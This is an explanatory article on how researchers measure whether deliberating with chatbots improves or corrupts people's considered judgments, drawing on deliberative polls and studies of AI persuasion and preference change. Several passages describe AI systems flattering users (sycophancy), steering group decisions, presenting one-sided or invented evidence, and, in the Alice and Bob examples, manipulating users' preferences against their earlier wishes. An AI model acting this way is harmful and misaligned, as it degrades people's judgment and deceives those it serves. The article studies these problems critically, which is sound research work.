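# Measuring whether AI-mediated deliberation improves or degrades people's considered judgments

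## Considered judgments and the roles AI plays in deliberation

AI-mediated deliberation is reasoning about a contested policy or moral question with an AI system that informs, questions, summarises, facilitates or argues. A policy question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. People often change their views during this kind of deliberation. Researchers in political science, philosophy and computer science want to know whether these changes improve or degrade people's judgment, and much of the difficulty is in measuring this.

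Suppose a woman opposes a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. On a survey, she rates her support for a payment of $1,500 a month at 2 out of 5. After discussing the idea with a chatbot for ten minutes, she rates it 4. The chatbot may have given her a cost estimate that was new to her, and after some thought she decided that it answered her main objection. That estimate may have been false. The chatbot may have given her accurate facts from only one side, or praised her open mind until disagreeing felt rude. Or she may have read the question more carefully the second time. Her ratings would be the same in each case, so they can't show whether her judgment improved.

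How many people change their minds, and in which direction, also depends on how the chatbot behaves. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study of 83 people, found that 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue against each American voter's existing position on basic income. Supporters became less favourable to it, and opponents became more favourable. The chatbot's instructions set the direction of these changes, so the changes are not evidence about the merits of basic income.

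Some influence is clearly welcome. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) give the example of a user who changes their mind because a chatbot explained the details of a complex policy, and they treat distinguishing such cases from manipulation as the field's central problem. A change is reflective if it comes about through reasons the person can inspect, weigh and reject. Corruption is a change produced by deception, pressure, flattery or one-sided selection, however good the reasons are.

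### What makes a judgment considered

The idea of a considered judgment has one source in moral philosophy and another in survey research. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) applied the term to judgments in which our moral capacities are most likely to be "displayed without distortion". He proposed setting aside judgments that people make with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgments come from people with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. Rawls was writing about justice, but he added that similar criteria identify considered judgments of any kind. He used them as revisable starting points in the search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgments, principles and background beliefs fit together. Brophy (2025) recounts in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium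 in LLM Alignment* that the philosopher Norman Daniels listed further criteria, such as time for reflection and awareness of the relevant facts.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll because many people who answer opinion polls have hardly thought about the question. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, cites Philip Converse's earlier finding that answers to the same question two years apart roughly fitted a model in which a few people answer consistently and a much larger number answer at random. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. It aims to show what the public would think "if it thought more earnestly and had more information".

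Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set five conditions for deliberative discussion. It must be informed, meaning that reasonably accurate facts support the arguments, and balanced, meaning that arguments meet contrary arguments. It must be conscientious, meaning that participants talk and listen with civility, and substantive, meaning that they weigh arguments on their merits and not by who makes them. It must also be comprehensive, meaning that every point of view held by a significant part of the population gets attention. These conditions concern procedure and don't specify which conclusion people should reach, or even what style of thinking they should use to reach it.

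The two accounts only partly overlap. Rawls's conditions concern a person's situation and state of mind, so someone could meet them alone, whereas Fishkin's describe an exchange with people who disagree. Rawls also excludes judges who stand to gain, which would rule out most taxpayers on a question of tax, and Fishkin's list has no equivalent. Rawls's exclusion of judgments in which people have little confidence is harder to apply to deliberation with AI, because a flattering chatbot could make someone surer of a view without giving them any new reason for it.

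As a working definition based on what both share, a considered judgment is a view that a person holds after having relevant information, opposing reasons and time to think, in conditions that favour sound judgment. Such a judgment can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* records the objection that someone might have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly and still make a gross mistake with full confidence. The definition also gives a reason not to treat the "before" answer as the person's real view. If the woman's 2 was a guess, the chatbot did not displace a settled conviction, and the useful question is how well she thought before answering 4.

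### What an AI system can do in a deliberation

An AI system can enter this process at several points. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps an individual learn about the topic, a coach that asks clarifying questions, and a mediator that drafts statements of common ground for a group, with or without a human in charge. Other lists are more detailed. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) includes translation and help with writing, and *Agora* (2026) cites a count of eleven possible uses across the life of a citizens' assembly. Persuasion research adds an AI system that argues for a side. For measurement, five roles cover most of the evidence.

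| Role of the AI system | How it could help judgment | How it could harm judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying information | It fills gaps in what a person knows. | It gets facts wrong or selects them from one side. |
| Arguing | It confronts a person with strong opposing reasons. | It wins through false claims or pressure. |
| Asking reflective questions | It draws out assumptions the person had not noticed. | Its questions lead towards a fixed conclusion. |
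| Facilitating a live group | It brings in quiet members and facts that only one person knows. | It shifts the group's decision without anyone noticing. |
| Writing a group statement | It finds wording that people on different sides accept. | It drops a minority's objection or settles on something bland. |

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can undermine any of these roles and is hard for users to detect. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), people consistently rate sycophantic chatbots as more trustworthy than other chatbots.

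AI facilitation can improve or degrade a group's judgments. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with a correct answer. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. All the facts together favoured one candidate, but each member's own facts favoured another. In some groups, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. The LLM was not given the correct answer. All three members chose correctly in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of those with one.

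In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real donations among charities. LLM facilitators moved the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points but did not significantly increase agreement within the groups. This is steering, the movement of people's views or a group's decision in a direction set by the AI system. Participants preferred the facilitated discussions, mostly because these felt more inclusive, although measures of equal participation did not improve. These results are compatible with those of Córdova and colleagues, but only Córdova and colleagues can say that their groups decided better, because their hiring problem has a correct answer and the charity problem does not.

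### How experiments isolate the effect

The basic instrument is the before-and-after survey, in which the same people answer the same question twice. But answers also change without deliberation, because people hear the news between surveys or think about the topic after being asked about it. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined two large online deliberative polls in which some people only filled in the surveys, with no briefing or discussion. Their opinions had generally converged by the second survey. A researcher who looked only at the deliberators could easily have credited some of that convergence to deliberation.

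People who answer the surveys but don't receive the treatment form a control group, and the estimated effect is the difference between the changes in the two groups' answers. The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment ensures that they differ at the start only by chance in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994 on the topic of crime, had no randomly assigned control group, so Luskin and colleagues call it a quasi-experiment.

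The control group's task determines which effects a comparison can isolate. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI system about travel, which removes the effect of merely using a chatbot. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used two control conditions. Before a group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked reflective questions, some wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and some watched an irrelevant video. The writing condition made it possible to separate the benefit of the chatbot from the benefit of stopping to think.

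Researchers usually report the result as an effect size in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures spread, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. One common version, Cohen's *d*, is

*d* = (average in the treatment group − average in the control group) / pooled standard deviation,

where "pooled" means that the spread comes from both groups together. The division puts a five-point scale and an eleven-point scale on the same footing. In the experiment of Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 SD towards the side the chatbot argued. That was 0.49 points on the five-point scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. When they treated support for the $1,500 payment as a yes vote and everything else as a no, the shift came to 21 percentage points. Half a point sounds slight and 21 points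 would overturn most referendums, yet both figures describe the same conversations. A modest average shift can carry many people across the line between yes and no when they start close to it.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 estimate ran from 0.305 to 0.412. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true effect. In another arm of the experiment, a chatbot worked arguments into users' ordinary conversations over eight weeks, and the effect was 0.034 SD, with a confidence interval that extended down to zero. The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including the 40% whose conversations never touched on basic income. It therefore measures the effect of the whole campaign, which is smaller than the effect of the arguments on the people who encountered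 them.

Preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, guards against a different error. Researchers who collect many outcomes can nearly always find one that looks impressive. Hewitt and colleagues preregistered their comparison between chatbot conversations and deliberative polls, but not their later analysis of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The 21-point figure from Velez and colleagues came from an analysis they devised afterwards, and Parisi and colleagues label their evidence of steering exploratory. Such findings may be real, but they need testing in a new study more urgently than preregistered results do.

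### Average change and individual change

Most of these figures are averages, which can hide who moved and how far. Suppose four people rate a policy at 1, 3, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If each moves halfway to the average of 5, they end at 3, 4, 6 and 7. If instead the 1 becomes a 7, the 3 a 6, the 7 a 4 and the 9 a 3, the final set of answers is identical, with the same average and spread. But people switch sides of the midpoint only in the second case, where all four do.

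Goyal and colleagues argue that the orderly drift fits either conformity or regression to the mean, in which extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again. They think reshuffling suggests that people reconsidered. But reshuffling could also be noise, since people with barely formed opinions change places at random, a possibility that Fishkin and Luskin raise about individual changes in deliberative polls. If deliberators reshuffle more than a control group that only took the surveys, random answering is a less likely explanation.

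A randomised experiment can estimate a conversation's average effect, because the control group's answers approximate what the treated group would have said without it. It can't establish what the woman who moved from 2 to 4 would have said without the conversation. Judging whether her change was reflective requires evidence about how it happened.

### What researchers can measure

Opinions are the easiest thing to record. Researchers can ask people in a survey what their position is, how certain they are, or whether the conversation changed their mind. About 44% of the participants who discussed policy with a chatbot told Hewitt and colleagues that it had. None of these answers shows what caused the change.

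Li and colleagues scored discussion transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which rates contributions for justification, respect and constructiveness. Groups whose members had first talked with the reflective chatbot scored 0.31 SD higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 SD higher than groups that had reflected in writing. A good discussion can leave someone's thinking unchanged, so other measures assess reasoning by testing whether a person's preferences fit their stated reasons and principles, or whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policy.

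Accuracy is the firmest standard where it applies. Córdova and colleagues could count correct decisions, and the organisers of the Manchester poll could ask whether British courts were allowed to sentence a murderer to death (they were not). Knowing that fact does not settle whether courts should have that power. Most public disputes centre on value questions, which have no agreed answers to score against, so people's knowledge can improve while the quality of their final judgments remains uncertain.

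The remaining criterion is later endorsement, meaning whether the person still endorses their view after time has passed and they know more about what influenced them. A researcher might return to the woman a month later, tell her that the chatbot had instructions to argue for basic income, show her the best replies to its arguments, and ask whether she stands by her 4. If she does and can say why, her answer is better evidence of her considered judgment than the original rating. It is still not proof, because she may defend the view only because she already holds it.

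## Criteria that separate reflective change from corruption

A researcher needs a standard as well as data to decide whether the woman who moved from 2 to 4 on basic income thought the matter through or was led there. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed standards that fall roughly into four groups. A change of view might count as reflective because of how it came about (process), because the new view is better informed or more accurate (outcome), because the person approves of the change (endorsement), or because a procedure agreed to be fair would have produced it (procedure). Each type of standard works well in some cases and badly in others, and each requires different measurements.

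### Process

If what matters is how a change came about, the main distinction is between giving people reasons and manipulating them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs.

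Not everyone uses the words this way. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reserves "persuasion" for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. A report that a chatbot "persuaded" people may therefore not make clear which kind of influence it had.

Manipulation is hard to define precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sets out three main accounts and finds counterexamples to each. On the first, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover little beyond subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as people imagine. If it means any hidden influence, it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which aren't hidden. If it means any non-rational influence, it includes graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which don't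 seem manipulative. A second account treats manipulation as trickery that leads people into false beliefs, unsuitable emotions, or too much attention to something barely relevant to the choice. This leaves out nagging, which involves no trick. A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This explains nagging but leaves out trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will fit every case, and thinks influences are manipulative to varying degrees.

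Many of these accounts also require the manipulator to have certain intentions, which makes them hard to apply to AI. The Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase a target behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. For measurement, it seems best to examine how the influence works and leave open whether the system intended anything.

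Moti Gorin argues that manipulative influence fails to track reasons, and Claudia Mills argues that a manipulator will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning some people to a chatbot that gives strong arguments and others to one that gives weak arguments in the same friendly tone. If both groups changed their judgments equally, the quality of the arguments probably did not cause the change, provided that people can normally tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. Researchers can also check transcripts for false claims, missing counterarguments, flattery and pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception and tactics such as gaslighting as most likely to harm the process of deciding, flattery used to build trust and rapport as less likely, and personalisation as least likely.

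Real conversations often mix the two kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies. Persuasion without manipulation can also lead to a poor decision. In another of their examples, good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

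### Outcome

The allergic child is a reason to look at outcomes as well. Other things equal, a view based on true and relevant beliefs is better than one based on mistakes. This criterion works best when the original view depended on a factual error. Suppose the woman opposed basic income because she thought only unemployed people would receive it. A quiz before and after the conversation can show that she corrected this error, and a control group can show that the conversation caused the correction.

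People can come to hold accurate beliefs for bad reasons. Suppose a participant greatly overestimates the cost of a basic income, and a chatbot invents a study whose figure happens to be nearly right. Her estimate improves, although she would have accepted a wildly wrong figure just as readily. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation allows for such cases, because it holds that a manipulated person may do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

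A benefit to the person does not settle whether the influence was acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably be glad of the result but still think it better if the friend had found an honest way to help. Outcomes also vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the same encouragement to count calories can bring one user to a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. Advice that improves the average outcome may therefore still leave some people worse off.

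### Endorsement

The person whose view changed has some claim to judge the change. She may know things about her reasons that no transcript shows, and it would be odd to call a change corrupt if she fully understood and welcomed it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be, from preferences about how one's preferences are formed. Someone might be happy to support basic income and still resent having been flattered into it. A survey that asks only whether she is glad she changed her mind will miss that resentment.

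Endorsement is most convincing when a person gives it both before and after the change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better. Such a person wants the change, takes part in it and can stop at any time.

A person's approval of a change in their views is less convincing when the influence that changed them also produced the approval. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging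 her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, which would have horrified her at the start, but she is now truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did.

Relying on a person's earlier judgment doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Researchers can at least collect both judgments by asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, and afterwards how they judge the influence they experienced. Studies of regret in real conversations usually have only the later judgment.

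### Procedure

Researchers can also agree on a fair procedure for people to reach a view, and then compare the AI system's influence with that procedure's effect. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, propose that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. They assume that opinions in these polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. Researchers can apply this standard to a question with no agreed correct answer, such as how to tax wealth, without deciding in advance which conclusion is right. DeliberationBench compares how far, and in which direction, opinions move under the two kinds of influence.

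Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving faulty arguments or only one side. A different result doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot made people's judgments worse, because Hewitt and colleagues accept that some forms of influence might be better for people's thinking than a deliberative poll. For example, a patient chatbot might answer questions that a shy person would never ask in a group. This is one reason nobody should train a chatbot simply to reproduce poll results. A poll's average shift also doesn't show what any particular person would have concluded.

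### True facts from one side

The four criteria can lead to different verdicts even in a fairly ordinary case. Suppose the woman asks a chatbot to explain basic income, and everything it tells her is true, relevant and favourable to the policy. She moves from 2 to 4, and a month later she says she is glad she did. Chatbots may well persuade people in this way, since Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK in which models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive.

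Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, which the chatbot gave her, but El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a chatbot can distort a choice, since it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. Whether the conversation meets the process criterion therefore depends largely on what she thought the chatbot was doing. If it had told her that it would make the case for basic income, she could have allowed for that, as jurors do when they listen to a barrister. If she thought she was getting an overview, the chatbot misled her, even though it said nothing false.

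The chatbot isn't justified in selecting all its facts from one side just because every explanation leaves something out. The Encyclopedia uses an analogy to answer a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle design choices that steer people's decisions. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview.

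The outcome criterion can give opposite results depending on whether the researcher measures how many facts a participant knows or how accurately she judges the balance of evidence. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on basic income, five for and five against. Before the conversation, she knew one fact on each side. Afterwards, she knows all five in favour but still only one against. Her quiz score has risen from 2 out of 10 to 6, but she now sees the evidence as five to one in favour, when before she correctly saw it as evenly balanced.

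She was later glad that her view had changed, which satisfies the simplest form of the endorsement criterion. But if she doesn't know what the chatbot left out, she can't properly approve of how she reached her new view. The procedure criterion doesn't settle the case either. The conversation was nothing like a deliberative poll, which would have given her both sides. But if people in such a poll also moved towards support, her view changed in the expected direction.

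Counting the criteria the change passes would not help much, because the verdicts depend on details the example leaves out. One is whether she would stay at 4 after a researcher told her the rest of the facts. If she goes back to 2, her new view depended on which facts she had been given. If she stays at 4, comparing people like her with a randomly assigned group that hears both sides from the start would help show whether she kept her view for good reasons or merely because she was attached to it. If the group that heard both sides ends up less supportive, the one-sided start probably had an effect that the later correction didn't undo.

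Even if she stays at 4 for good reasons, the chatbot still treated her badly, so its conduct and her present view should be judged separately. A change that began in corruption can lead to a considered judgment if the person later examines the other side properly, but the chatbot should get no credit for later examination that it didn't help with.

### When values change

The missing facts are less decisive if the woman's values have changed. Suppose she now knows all ten facts and still supports basic income because she has come to care more about protecting people from poverty than about rewarding work. There may be no further fact that would show whether her earlier view or her current one is right.

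Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish genuine value change from learning. When someone's preferences change because they have learned something or reasoned better, the new preferences are better informed than the old ones. In genuine value change, someone's informed preferences change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

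AI systems need not leave people's values exactly as they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value changes or prevent legitimate ones. Kroner Dale and colleagues argue that a model rewarded during training for keeping users' views the same might stop them from changing their minds even when they want to.

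Carroll and colleagues show formally why it is hard to say which influence is best. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including every preference, belief or emotion that affects how the person evaluates things. *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the score that someone in that state would give to an event. A policy π is a rule for how the AI system behaves. The value of a policy, as judged from state θ, is

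EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) = E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s<sub>t+1</sub>*) ], summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the situation at step *t*, *a<sub>t</sub>* is what the AI system does, *s<sub>t+1</sub>* is the situation that follows, and *H* is the number of steps. The formula gives the total score that a person in state θ would expect to award if the system followed π. A case is normatively ambiguous when no single policy gets the highest score from every state of mind the person could reach.

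Their example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. As he is now, Bob wants the system never to show him any. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to do so. The best policy therefore depends on whose scores count:

- If Bob scores each step as he feels at the time, the first exposure costs 100 points and each later one earns 100. The system comes out ahead by the third step, so it should convert him.
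- If only Bob's final state counts, converting him pays off immediately.
- If only his initial state counts, the system should leave him alone. But had Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would tell the system to keep him one, and to draw him back if he drifted away.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of them relies on the states of mind the person would have gone through without the AI system, which is roughly what a control group estimates in an experiment. This is a sensible baseline for detecting influence, but using it as a standard of good judgment rules out the possibility that the AI system could help someone do better than they would have alone.

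Their most cautious proposal is to allow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing from every state of mind the person could reach:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every reachable θ,

where π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes. Applied to the woman, this rule might let a chatbot give her balanced facts, if she would want them both as an opponent and as a supporter of basic income. It would probably not let the chatbot set out to make her care more about poverty.

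Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. We might feel differently about Bob if the system were introducing him to a demanding kind of music that he disliked at first and came to love. So even perfect records of what people approve of before and after a change can't show whether it was legitimate. A researcher also has to know what the influence was and how it worked.

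People's preferences about how their values change can help separate reflective change from corruption. Someone may be willing to have their priorities changed by meeting people in poverty or arguing with a friend, but not by flattery or anything they wouldn't notice. If researchers record these preferences before the person talks to the chatbot, they can judge the change by a standard the chatbot had no chance to influence. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak higher-order preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

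### The search for a neutral standard

A critic may object that no neutral standard exists, because every criterion so far favours some way of making up one's mind. Franklin and colleagues make much of this argument. Theorists often identify a person's real interests with what the person would prefer given full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. But choosing those conditions already expresses a preference about how people should form preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A woman who came to support basic income while angry about a neighbour's eviction might say that the anger helped her see what mattered, whereas Rawls would set aside a judgment made while upset. The criterion of balance is open to the same objection, because someone has to decide which opposing views to include in the briefing.

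A common reply is that people can agree on a fair process while disagreeing about conclusions. Most people who lose a court case or an election can still accept that the procedure was fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this to AI in general, arguing that the people affected should negotiate the standards for each role an AI system plays, even though their values diverge. A supporter and an opponent of basic income could both accept that a chatbot must not invent studies and must give the best argument for each side. This rule protects them both, because neither knows which side the next chatbot will favour.

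I find this reply convincing for some standards and less so for others. El-Sayed and colleagues report a widespread consensus that it is wrong to harm people's decision-making by manipulating them, and people who agree on little else will probably accept rules against deception and pressure. Rules about what to include will be harder to agree on. A scientist may think that equal time for a fringe theory misleads people, and a religious believer may reject a process that gives scripture no special authority. Procedural standards are therefore not neutral, though many more people can accept them than would accept any particular conclusion about basic income.

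Researchers can test how acceptable their standard is before a study begins. They can show the chatbot's instructions and briefing materials to committed supporters and opponents of the policy, and ask both groups whether they would accept the process whichever way opinion moved. If both say yes, neither side can easily dismiss the result as corrupt just because opinion moved against it.

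## Deliberative polls: surveying opinion before and after discussion

Organisers of deliberative polls already ask people on opposing sides to check the process before it starts. For America in One Room, a national poll held in Dallas in September 2019, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event in enough detail to show what each step of a deliberative poll is meant to rule out.

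### The procedure step by step

The organisers start with a random sample because volunteers represent the public poorly. People who attend an open meeting on immigration tend to care about it already, and a campaign group can fill the room with its supporters. For America in One Room, the research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from a standing panel that represents the country.

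These voters took the first survey before they saw any of the project's materials. Reading the briefing first could have shifted their "before" answers, and the poll would then not have measured part of the change. The survey asked them to rate 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

The briefing set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Many partisans hear mostly from their own side and may never have heard a good argument from the other. A balanced briefing keeps the discussion from depending on the arguments participants happen to bring.

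The organisers then assigned people at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Random assignment keeps friends and political allies from clustering. Moderators tried to cover the arguments in the briefing and invited participants to raise others, without revealing their own views. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The groups held no votes or shows of hands and did not have to reach agreement, which was meant to reduce the pressure to conform.

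A group of 13 can still share a mistake or lack a fact it needs. So each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another, and could send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers during the event.

Just before leaving, the participants answered the original questions again, in confidence. A control group of 844 people answered them over roughly the same period without any briefing or discussion, so that the researchers could account for the effects of news events and of being asked twice. The controls came from the same NORC panel, but they only had to fill in surveys, while the deliberators had to give up a long weekend. Comparing how much each group changed removes any constant difference between their opinions, but people who accept such an invitation may also be more willing to change their minds, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

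### What the two surveys can show

The simplest measure is net change, the difference between the average answer before and after discussion. Movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so researchers also calculate gross change, the average distance that individuals moved in either direction. Across 21 deliberative polls in Europe, the United States, China and Australia, the mean net change was 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the mean gross change was 0.203, so more than half of the individual movement cancelled out.

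A second result is the spread of opinion. In the two online polls that Goyal and colleagues examined, where the survey-only groups converged, the deliberators converged on some issues and moved apart on others, so agreement is not a reliable sign that deliberation has taken place. To measure how far people changed places, Goyal and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is

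τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who swap) / all pairs.

In the earlier example of four people who start at 1, 3, 7 and 9, τ is 1 if everyone moves halfway to the average, because their order stays the same, and −1 if they end at 7, 6, 4 and 3, because their order reverses. The deliberators had a lower τ than the controls on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, so random answering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

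The distance between political parties is the gap between their average answers. Fishkin and colleagues applied the same idea to feelings, using a "thermometer" on which higher ratings mean warmer feelings towards a party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13.07 points among the deliberators and fell by 0.69 among the controls, so the estimated effect is 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points. This calculation, called a difference-in-differences, works equally well for opinions.

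Of these measures, only knowledge questions have right answers. If deliberators go from 40% correct to 60% while controls go from 40% to 45%, the gain from deliberation is 15 points, not 20. The controls may have improved because they looked up an answer after the first survey. If the quiz covers the same facts as the briefing, a high score shows that people absorbed the briefing, including any slant in its choice of facts. A fairer quiz would include facts that are awkward for each side and that advocates on both sides consider important.

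### What happened in America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that met two criteria for extreme partisan polarisation. At least 15% of Democrats had to start at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of those in each party who took a position had to be on the same side as its extreme members. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Relative to the control group, they converged significantly on 20, including one on which they ended up on the same side.

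The averages for five proposals show how varied the movements were:

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of refugees resettled in the US | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
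| Fund a savings bond for every child born | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between the parties can narrow even when both move in the same direction. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the midpoint, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction. On savings bonds, both parties became more hostile, and support among Democrats fell from 62% to 21%. Some Democrats worried about the cost of the economic proposals, and some thought a single national minimum wage ignored local differences.

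The people who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some convergence was almost guaranteed, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards. The better evidence is that the convergence remained significant on all 26 after comparison with the controls. The same caution applies to the finding that people with the most extreme opinions warmed most to the other party. Democrats who gave extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 questions raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24, but they had started with the most room to rise, and this breakdown covers only the deliberators, not the controls.

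Fishkin and colleagues had expected the parties to converge because many partisans had formed their views from one-sided arguments. They also thought people who have to explain their reasons to others, and who feel that their views matter, are more likely to aim for accuracy than to defend their side. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because nobody measured whether participants were trying to be accurate or to defend their side.

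### From human moderators to an automated one

An in-person weekend like the one in Dallas is expensive, and every small group needs a trained moderator. Researchers at Stanford developed a video platform that runs the discussion automatically. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes its speaking queues and its prompts to quiet participants. Participants who used the platform in a deliberative poll in Japan were about as satisfied as those in an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic. This was a useful early check on whether people would tolerate the software, but people can enjoy a discussion that does nothing for their judgment, and the comparison was between two separate events.

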